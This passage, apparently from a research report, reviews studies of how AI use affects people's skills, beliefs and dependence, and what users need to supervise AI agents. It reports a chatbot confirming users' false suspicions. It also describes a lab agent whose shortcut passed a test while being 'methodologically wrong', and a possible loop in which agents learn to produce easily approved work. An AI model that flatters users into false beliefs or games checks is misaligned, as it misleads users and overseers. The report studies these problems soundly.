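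Training with AI does not always weaken learners' skills. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did about as well without it as other beginners, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. Their training included modifying code by hand, which may have given them practice that the heaviest AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study missed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI detection later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But they compared the records of only six doctors, so this is weak, correlational evidence.

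Long-term evidence is scarce and so far correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such relationship among users linked to elite competitions. Elite programmers may use AI to supplement their practice while others use it as a substitute, or the competitions, which forbid AI, may select for people who use it as a supplement.

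*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why current evidence does not settle whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but mainly capture the skills they already have, while the experiments that measure learning are too small to show what is happening across a society.

### Beliefs, values and choices

A person can keep all her skills and still let an AI decide what she believes or does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

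Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a user wanted Claude to confirm a suspicion, such as that colleagues or the police were spying on her, and Claude did. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent Claude's words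 unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users came back to say they regretted a message Claude had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". These percentages are probably too low, because many people who regret a message will not return to tell the chatbot. The figures for potential harm may overstate actual harm, since a user can ask for a verdict on their partner and then ignore it.

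To find out whether users disliked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more favourable ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users appeared to have judged or acted against their own values. This is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs of such cases.

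These are correlations, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. But it makes sense that users would object to a message that felt wrong and not to a false belief, which feels true to whoever holds it. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a chatbot respects people's autonomy, and using it to guide training could be harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

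An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman and colleagues discuss, found that a biased writing assistant can change users' opinions, a causal effect that conversation records cannot establish. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from an assistant that the researchers had biased for or against it. They became more likely than a control group to express the assistant's view, both in their posts and in a later survey of their opinions. Only 10% noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with their existing opinion, and only 30% when it disagreed. Most participants therefore had no reason to ask whether the opinion was their own. The experiment does not show how long the new opinions lasted, and views about social media may be easier to change than a person's deepest commitments.

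### Heavy use and dependence

Independence also includes being able to do without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured emotional dependence by asking how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and whether being without it distressed them.

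People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more dependent on it. They were also lonelier and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues took their earlier scores into account. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Lonely people may seek out the chatbot, and something else, such as a break-up, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether using one made people more dependent or lonely overall.

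Contrary to some common assumptions, at equal levels of use, people randomly assigned to the engaging voice became less dependent than those assigned to text, and people assigned personal topics became less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons are not purely experimental, because the engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text) and the analysis adjusts for that extra time. Average use was only about five minutes a day and dependence was low at the start, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

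### How delegation can extend autonomy

Most of these studies compare people who use AI with people who can do the task themselves, but many users can't. A blind man who has a chatbot read out his post no longer needs to show his bank statements to a neighbour. A woman with a painful hand condition can dictate a rough complaint and have AI turn it into a letter. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might learn from a chatbot that she can appeal against her eviction. All three gain control over something important without giving up a skill.

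Buijsman and colleagues accept that depending on technology for one task often increases a person's autonomy overall. For example, a programmer who uses AI may lose some ability to write code unaided but produce better code than before. They worry much less about losing such skills than about losing control over one's decisions and values. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation.

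AI can also help people become more independent. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not supply answers. The programme appeared to help the students manage their own learning.

These benefits depend on the quality of the help. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. People without alternatives are also the least able to check what they are told. The chatbot widens the tenant's options, but she has no lawyer to check its advice, so she is more exposed to its mistakes.

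### When a lost skill matters

A common argument is that losing a skill matters when someone needs it to check the machine, even though few people regret being unable to navigate by the stars. In its summary of the programming trial, Anthropic similarly argues that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

The reply is convincing where checking work requires the same knowledge as doing it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for instance, better programmers fixed more of the silent errors. If detection software misses a polyp, only a doctor who still searches the screen herself will find it.

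The reply is weaker where an easier check exists, because people often need only a small part of a skill to check a result. A driver can tell from the road signs that her navigation system has sent her to the wrong town, even if she can't navigate by the stars. A florist who has forgotten long division can use a calculator, as long as she has enough sense of numbers to notice that thirty roses should not cost €3,000.

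People can also keep a skill and fail to use it. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message still knew how to read their instruments. The need for oversight is a reason to preserve certain skills, but people who have them may still supervise poorly.

Not every user needs every skill. The florist can manage without legal training if lawyers test contract-reading agents and report the results. But those lawyers have to learn their trade, and beginners in many professions learn by doing routine work, which is also the easiest work to hand to AI. Bainbridge's plant operators had run the process by hand before their skills faded. A trainee who starts with AI may never develop those skills, and her employer may not find out until it needs her to check the AI's work.

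## Can people discipline their own use of AI?

An employer can make a trainee do some of the work by hand, but a private user has to decide for herself when to check the AI and when to work without it, and then keep to that decision when she is busy. She can fail because she does not know that an output needs checking, or because she knows and still doesn't check it. One participant in the experiments on finished work called lax checking a "discipline problem", but many users who missed errors had done some checking and did not know where to look.

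Better information can help a user who doesn't know what to check. If she knows but still doesn't do it, she needs an easier check or a way to commit to checking in advance.

### Why people skip checks they meant to make

Economists explain many broken resolutions by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose the florist's agent places her weekly order with a wholesaler. Reading through the order takes her c minutes, the chance that it contains a mistake is p, and a mistake would cost her L minutes to put right. If reading the order would reveal the mistake, the check saves her p·L minutes on average. When she plans her week, the check is worth including if

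c < p · L

When the order arrives, she has to make the effort at once, but any benefit comes later. Present bias shrinks the later benefit by a factor β, which is less than 1, so she carries out the check only if

c < β · p · L

Say the check takes 5 minutes, 2% of orders contain a mistake, each mistake loses her 300 minutes and β is 0.7. On Sunday she plans to check, because the expected benefit is 6 minutes, more than the check takes. Both the effort and the benefit are still in the future, so β shrinks them equally and doesn't affect her decision. On Tuesday the effort is immediate and β shrinks only the benefit, which now feels like 4.2 minutes. She skips the check, though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

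If she never checked, she would save 500 minutes over 100 orders but expect to lose 600 minutes to two bad ones. She is unlikely to notice a net loss as small as 100 minutes, because in most weeks she loses no time by skipping the check.

With these figures, present bias affects only checks that take between 4.2 and 6 minutes. She does quicker checks anyway, and slower ones aren't worth doing. If an interface cut the check from five minutes to four, she would do it without any extra willpower and gain an average of 2 minutes per order. Perfect willpower with a five-minute check would gain her only 1 minute. If the agent's error rate fell to 1%, the planned benefit would be only 3 minutes and she would be right to skip the check. She would also be right to skip it if she caught too few errors. At the 39% rate at which programmers fixed silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me*, five minutes of checking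 would save her about 2.3 minutes.

Ignorance distorts people's estimates of p and L. If the florist believes that 1% of orders are wrong when the true figure is 2%, she never plans the check, so willpower makes no difference.

The value of 0.7 is only an illustration. Experiments that pay people for correct answers offer a rough test of the idea, because pay makes the benefit of care more immediate. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents for a correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. PsyPost reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from greater effort and how much from knowing the chatbot could be wrong.

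Pay helped less in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which used a chatbot that was usually wrong. Pay raised AI users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Lack of effort therefore seems to explain part of the problem, but probably not most of it.

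### Limits that phone users set for themselves

The best evidence on digital self-control comes from studies of phone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. It measured how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before temptation arose, and the phone blocked the app once the time ran out.

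*Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers' policy brief on the experiment, reports that 89% of the group set limits, though they were neither required nor paid to. Over 12 weeks, the group used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 16% reduction. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that they expected to have trouble keeping to their plans without it.

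In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and six weeks after they ended it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, because cutting back had made it easier to keep use down. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and attribute 31% of use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

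The limits probably worked as well as they did because the researchers guided people through setting them. Most phones now have a similar feature, but few people use it, partly because it is hard to find in the settings menu. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so some people who most need a limit may not look for one.

Deciding how strict a limit should be is also hard. A limit that users can lift at once restrains them little, but they may abandon the tool if they can never lift it. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes this as a universal challenge for such tools. Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend a limit, but only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. Present bias should affect this choice less, because a person who must wait is deciding about the near future, when the temptation may have passed.

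These results probably apply well to someone who talks to a chatbot late into the night and wishes she didn't, but less well to checking an AI's work. A phone can count minutes, but it can't measure whether the florist read her order or only opened it. Someone who cuts her AI use by a sixth may still check none of the rest. A phone user can also see that she has gone over her hour, whereas a skipped check usually leaves no sign that it was skipped.

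For the florist, a closer equivalent would be a rule that she sets in advance and the agent enforces, such as holding any order above €500 until the next morning. The phone experiment makes this idea promising but did not test it.

Break reminders require less of the user than limits do. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) notes that in studies of social media, goal reminders reduced distraction but also annoyed people. A reminder to check an AI's work might also become less effective with repetition, as phone permission warnings did.

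### Answering first and other kinds of friction

Friction is a deliberate pause or task in an interface that makes users think before going on. If they can't skip it, it works even when their willpower fails. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs they called cognitive forcing functions. A typical one makes people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they have something to compare it with.

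*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such designs reduced automation bias in decisions about a single case more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. It also reports that, across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the present-bias model, in which people are more likely to check when checking takes less effort.

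Newer trials provide weaker evidence that friction helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for each of five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

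People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who asked "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked looking for assumptions to less accurate feedback than in the control group. The trial suggests that the kind of question matters, but it is weak evidence that asking a question helps.

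Chen and Gero compared six kinds of friction in a smaller trial, in which 24 people each wrote eight short paragraphs. In one version, participants had to write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. In others, they had to write a prompt of at least 20 words, hold down four keys to read the reply, or work with a chatbot that only asked questions. They also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI.

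With every kind of friction, people felt the text was more their own, but they also took longer and reported more work and frustration. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 minutes with the 20-word rule. All six versions took longer on average than writing without AI, so for a task this small, users might as well have written the paragraph themselves.

Participants later tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for the one written with a chatbot that only asked questions, and 0.88 for the one they wrote alone. Drafting an answer first did not clearly improve recall. Chen and Gero did not test whether friction helped anyone catch an error, and users can feel that a text is their own and still miss a mistake in it.

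Some participants also met the 20-word minimum for prompts without doing the thinking it was meant to produce. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

### Why users dislike the friction that helps them

Buçinca and colleagues found that people often considered the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful than the search for assumptions, although people accepted more faulty drafts when using the question. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in a study by Chen and colleagues. Users in that study preferred automated AI help because it took less effort, even though it helped their thinking less.

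Present bias would produce this pattern, because friction annoys users immediately, while the mistake it prevents would have come later. Users may never learn about the mistake they avoided. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would tend to remove effective friction while keeping friction that only seems effective.

Some complaints are justified, though. One of Chen and Gero's participants called supplying 100 words to get back 50 "not a good trade-off", and the time it took supports that view. Drafting an answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration of the six designs, so users might tolerate it, and the older experiments on single decisions also support it. It would suit a florist who guesses what her order should cost before she looks at the agent's total, but it would help her less with a termination clause, because she has no idea what to guess.

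### Training that changes behaviour

AI literacy training that tells people about AI's faults may not be enough to stop them from following its wrong advice. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave randomly chosen final-year school pupils a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, pupils who had read the text also ignored correct advice more often.

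Telling people to be suspicious can also backfire. Peters and Scharlau gave volunteers increasingly unreliable AI advice on classifying images. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a report from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, says that calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. In signal detection theory terms, such a warning may change a user's threshold for rejecting advice without making her better at telling good advice from bad.

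People can also make mistakes by being too suspicious of AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used a chatbot during a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer. Fewer students gave a wrong answer by following an incorrect suggestion.

Practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how chatbots work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a useful answer, judging the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers had left important information out of half the suggested prompts without telling the pupils.

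Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. Their final answers were also modestly better. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop, and did not test how long the improvement lasted or whether pupils checked facts against other sources. The pupils also faced a different task from those in Puppart and Aru's trial, so the contrast between reading and practice is only suggestive.

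Training can also teach people when not to use AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. The animation and the images reduced people's stated intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions without reducing it for lower-risk ones. Such selective caution is more useful than general suspicion of AI, but the researchers measured intentions, and present bias can keep people from acting on them.

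The same gap weakens the evidence on training for professionals. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the case for training teachers in AI rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

### Delayed access and practice without AI

A user can also postpone the AI's help until she has tried the task. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested this with 105 university students who read three short texts and answered questions. One group could use a chatbot throughout, and another could not use it at all. For the third group, the chatbot was unlocked by software designed to discourage early access and favour access after a student had struggled. All the students then took a test without AI and judged which of their answers were right.

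| Access to the chatbot | Average requests to it | Score without AI (out of 8) | Answers judged correctly (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 11.3 | 4.03 | 5.17 |
| Timed by software | 2.5 | 5.11 | 5.95 |
| None | 0 | 5.25 | 5.84 |

Students with timed access did clearly better than those with constant access, both on the test and at judging their own answers, but no better than students without AI. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using the chatbot less, since 43% of the timed group never used it. The findings are also limited because the researchers assigned whole sessions to one condition and strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot when it was available. The main limitation is that the software enforced the delay, so the trial did not test whether students would make themselves wait.

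Regular practice without AI is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. Rotter and colleagues' result covers about an hour, and the school and programming trials on lost learning were also short. None of these studies followed people who set aside time each week to work without AI.

Besides preserving a skill, such practice could help people estimate how often an agent is wrong. If the florist wrote every tenth order herself before looking at the agent's version, she would have an independent answer to compare with it. Over time, she would get a rough error rate, which she needs to decide whether checking is worthwhile. But at an error rate of 2%, she would need about 50 comparisons on average to find one mistake.

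### The rules people set for themselves

Some users have already set their own rules for using AI. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Most said their decision to use AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result, and less on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One used it only for things she already knew how to do.

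The developers said they kept their use under control by reviewing output before accepting it, refusing to use code they did not understand, asking the AI to explain its output, and continuing to practise without it. Career length made little difference, since an intern with four months' experience and a developer with a year's described similar rules.

They also described breaking the rule. One, working on a financial project, let AI write a business rule he did not understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse the operations. Another used AI to connect a program to Google Maps, which he did not know how to do, and still felt uneasy after a colleague reviewed the code.

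All of this is self-reported and may be unreliable. Nearly all the developers interviewed said that AI creates dependence, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. Some may have been right, but the phone users also underestimated their own future use, and people who think they have no self-control problem have little reason to set limits.

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) raises the same doubt. The 382 American undergraduates surveyed gave themselves an average of 5.11 out of seven for critically checking AI output, but only 3.54 for planning how they would use it. By their own account, they mostly decide how to use AI as they go along, when present bias is strongest.

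Records of behaviour are less encouraging. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats and code edits of 79 students on a web programming course. In the most reliant pattern of use, which made up 44% of the total, students asked for help without specifying what they needed and took the answer as given. The two results come from different students and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of themselves in questionnaires did not reliably predict what those same pupils did.

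The developers' main rule, to avoid AI where they lack the knowledge to judge it, would also be hard for a layperson to follow. The florist turns to AI for contracts because she lacks that knowledge. If she followed the rule literally, she could use AI only for the tasks where she needs help least. She could relax the rule by using AI wherever she can make some check, such as reading the clause it cites or telephoning the company.

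### Does self-discipline shift the blame?

Critics object that calls for self-discipline blame users for the effects of products that companies design to hold their attention. Social media supports their case. Allcott and colleagues note that companies continually test and refine features such as endless feeds and automatic playback, often to maximise the time people spend on their platforms. A company can run thousands of experiments on what makes users break the limits they set themselves. Allcott and colleagues also report that in March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million in damages for designing their platforms negligently.

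The phone experiment strengthens the objection in another way. When researchers showed people the limits and helped set them, 89% used them, but few people use the similar tools already on their phones. A difference in character is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Much of what looks like self-discipline depends on where a company puts a setting and how easily users can override it.

The objection applies differently to different AI products. A companion chatbot may earn more if people talk to it for longer, as a social network does. People buy an agent that places orders because it saves them attention, so its maker has a reason to make approval quick and checking optional. The florist would be more tempted to stop looking at such an agent altogether than to spend all evening with it, and a limit on her screen time would not prevent that.

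Employers can add to the pressure. Three of the developers whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed had employers who already set deadlines on the assumption that they would use AI. One of the three was the developer whose unchecked business rule went wrong. People who don't have time to check AI's work can't fix the problem by resolving to be more careful.

People using the same product behave very differently, so design is not solely to blame. Self-control problems added almost no time to some participants' phone use but hours to that of others. Companies also can't always tell a harmful feature from one that people enjoy and would choose again on reflection. In discussing AI tools that help people detect misinformation, the MIT Media Lab places responsibility on both the tools' design and how people use them.

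It is reasonable to expect users to set a rule when the product makes it easy to set and keep. If the florist's agent can't hold an order until morning, she has to rely on willpower every Tuesday, and the company chose to leave her in that position.

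## What conditions does user supervision need, and who must provide them?

To supervise AI, a user needs many things she can't supply herself, such as a setting that holds orders until morning. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that AI companies treat the user as a safety mechanism without giving her the means to be one. They name four things she needs: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

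### The four components of oversight

Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work. Observation means seeing enough of its steps and assumptions to interpret them. Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting which files it may open or by forbidding certain actions. Timely intervention means pausing, correcting or undoing its work before the damage spreads. The list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but it puts less weight on the overseer's motives and more on timing.

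Intervention depends on the other three components. Yet in the agents that Passi and Singh examined, companies had concentrated on intervention and, to a lesser extent, control. A confirmation prompt is easy to add, whereas a usable account of what an agent has done takes a long time to design, and the market rewards agents that finish tasks without interruption. The florist's cancellation agent had the same imbalance, giving her three chances to intervene but no way to observe the clause on page six.

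Part of the report comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and looked like a success, although it was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

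With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong number. The researchers caught it because they knew the rule, had a record of the agent's steps and took the time to read it. A layperson with only the tidy output file would have had no reason to look further. The case shows that people who check only final answers can miss such shortcuts, though one laboratory's experience isn't enough to estimate how often agents take them.

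A complete record is not enough either. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to work out which two US cities are farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh therefore want companies to show the few cues that would reveal a serious problem in time for users to act, and to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. This is sensible but may not be enough. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked an agent's claims to the relevant evidence, people found wrong answers faster but did not find more of them.

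*The Oversight Fallacy* divides responsibility between the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should make the agent's work easy to inspect and constrain. Deployers should give overseers time, training and the power to halt a process, and should secure access to records before anything goes wrong. At home, the florist has no deploying organisation, so she depends on the builder for nearly all of these conditions.

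### What each measure repairs

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects more than twenty measures that could support overseers. Some add friction, reduce the number of decisions the user faces or monitor how well she checks them. Others concern training, working hours and the design of the overseer's job. The paper makes an argument and reports no trials of its own. Many of the measures come from older research on other kinds of automation, so a measure that worked well there may still be untested on agents.

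The table combines the most important measures with the evidence from earlier experiments.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few, meaningful decision points | Attention fades over many prompts | Indirect: testers stopped 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts |
| Review of the plan | Users can't judge technical steps | Partial: users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't measure how many errors they catch |
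| Automatic checks for routine risks | Users miss known dangers | Tested on agents: a checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 14% |
| Reversible actions | Users notice the error too late | Proposal |
| Visible failure signals | Silent errors | Tested on agents, with mixed results |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Users defer to the machine | Tested on single decisions, with weaker results in newer trials of related designs |
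| Periods of manual work | Complacency and fading skill | Tested in a flight simulator |
| Time and authority to refuse | Pressure to approve | Proposal, with indirect support from experiments that paid people for accuracy |

Signal detection theory suggests why fewer prompts could help. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. Its overseer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones with a d′ of 1.5, and she considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the agent asks about every action, she stops about four of the dangerous ones and refuses about 34 harmless ones. If an automatic filter instead sends her only 90 requests, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, one request in ten is dangerous, so she has good reason to be more suspicious. She then stops about eight of the nine dangerous ones and again refuses about 34 harmless ones.

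This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes the 90 requests are no harder to judge than the rest. If they are harder and her d′ drops to 1, she would still stop about eight dangerous actions but would also refuse about 50 harmless ones. If the filter is good, she would still do much better than with 1,000 prompts.

Reviewing a plan can't reveal mistakes that the agent makes later. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The agent in the fly laboratory had a sound goal and was expected to follow a simple procedure, but it departed from that procedure. Plan review therefore needs to be followed by a check of the result.

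Reversible actions make a missed error less harmful. An agent could move deleted files to a bin for 30 days, or hold each email for an hour before sending it. This suits lay users because they often recognise a bad consequence more easily than its cause. The florist may not understand a script that deletes her old orders, but she will notice that they have gone. Cleared payments and leaked private data are much harder to recover, so an agent should save its prompts for actions that risk these outcomes.

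The last row matters most at work. An employee may have the authority to reject an agent's output and still approve it because she has a quota to meet. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations remove targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody oversee an output they benefit from. They also suggest rotating staff between tasks and sharing long jobs among several people. Older evidence supports one form of rotation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people in a flight simulator monitored an automatic system better after briefly doing its task by hand.

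Apart from taking breaks, a private user can copy few of these arrangements.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who rely on agents look for evidence less often and practice the task less, so they gradually lose the skill and alertness they need to step in. Training could then worsen the problem. A tired user approves almost anything fluent, and if a developer counts her approvals as success, the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

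The slogan would be easier to defend as "Oversight can degrade the overseer", because it covers two effects with different evidence. Attention certainly fades within a session. A lasting loss of skill is less certain, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and the clearest losses were among learners who never acquired the skill. Most of this research is also about people who used AI to complete a task, not people who spent the day checking it. Checking can even teach people if they get feedback, as may have happened with the programmers who looked for silent errors.

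Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to approve actions partway through a plan that is still changing, and that agents may improve faster than people can adapt. Evidence on whether people adapt is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers do, but experience with agents did not help programmers find silent errors.

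Other critics expect better tools and explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their measures are tools. But explanations can be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and no interface can fix an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer. This is a good reply for workplaces, but better tools are most of what anyone can offer the florist.

The third objection is that oversight will become obsolete once developers align AI, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes future advances, while laws and safety policies call for oversight now. They add that training AI on human approval will not help if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention.

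This answers the strong version of the objection but not a more modest one. To replace people in routine work, automatic checkers only have to do better than people, even if they make mistakes. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, they did better by a wide margin.

### How a planted-error test could certify oversight

The inventory includes planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. People who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Airports similarly use software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The paper gives no sample size or pass mark, and a certificate would need both.

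Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an overseer catches at least 80% of serious errors. A test with ten planted errors would be too small, because someone who catches only 70% would still catch eight or more of the ten in 38% of tests. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 45, an overseer whose true catch rate is 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is higher. But a good overseer who catches 90% of errors would also fail about 38% of the time. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 87, that failure rate would fall to about 12%.

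A realistic test also has to keep errors rare. People miss more targets when there are few to find, so a test in which every third output is wrong would overstate how well the overseer catches errors. If real errors occur once in 100 outputs, a test with 50 planted errors needs about 5,000 outputs. A user who checks 30 outputs a day would need more than five months to finish.

Testing each private user in this way is therefore impractical. A company could instead test its product by planting one error for each of many users, as Anthropic's vendor did with 1,053 testers. With that many testers, the measured catch rate of 13.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the sample included people like the florist, and not only professional testers, she could learn from such a test how well people like her supervise the product, but not how well she does so herself.

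An overseer who rejects every output has a perfect catch rate, so the test must also count false alarms. Rejecting one in 20 correct outputs may be acceptable if a rejection only sends the output to a specialist, but that would be far too often if the overseer's own answer replaced that of a system that is right 99% of the time.

Which errors a test includes matters as much as how many. A useful test would include silent errors as well as obvious ones, and report separately on errors that automatic checks had missed. In Anthropic's test, people caught only 5% of those missed errors. That figure measures what human approval adds better than their overall catch rate does.

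An overseer's passing result would soon go out of date, so testers should repeat the test when a new model makes different kinds of mistakes. They should plant errors late in a session as well as early, because attention fades. They must also ensure that a planted error can do no harm if the overseer approves it.

Employees should know that such tests take place. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it. Overseers might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

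### What EU law requires, and of whom

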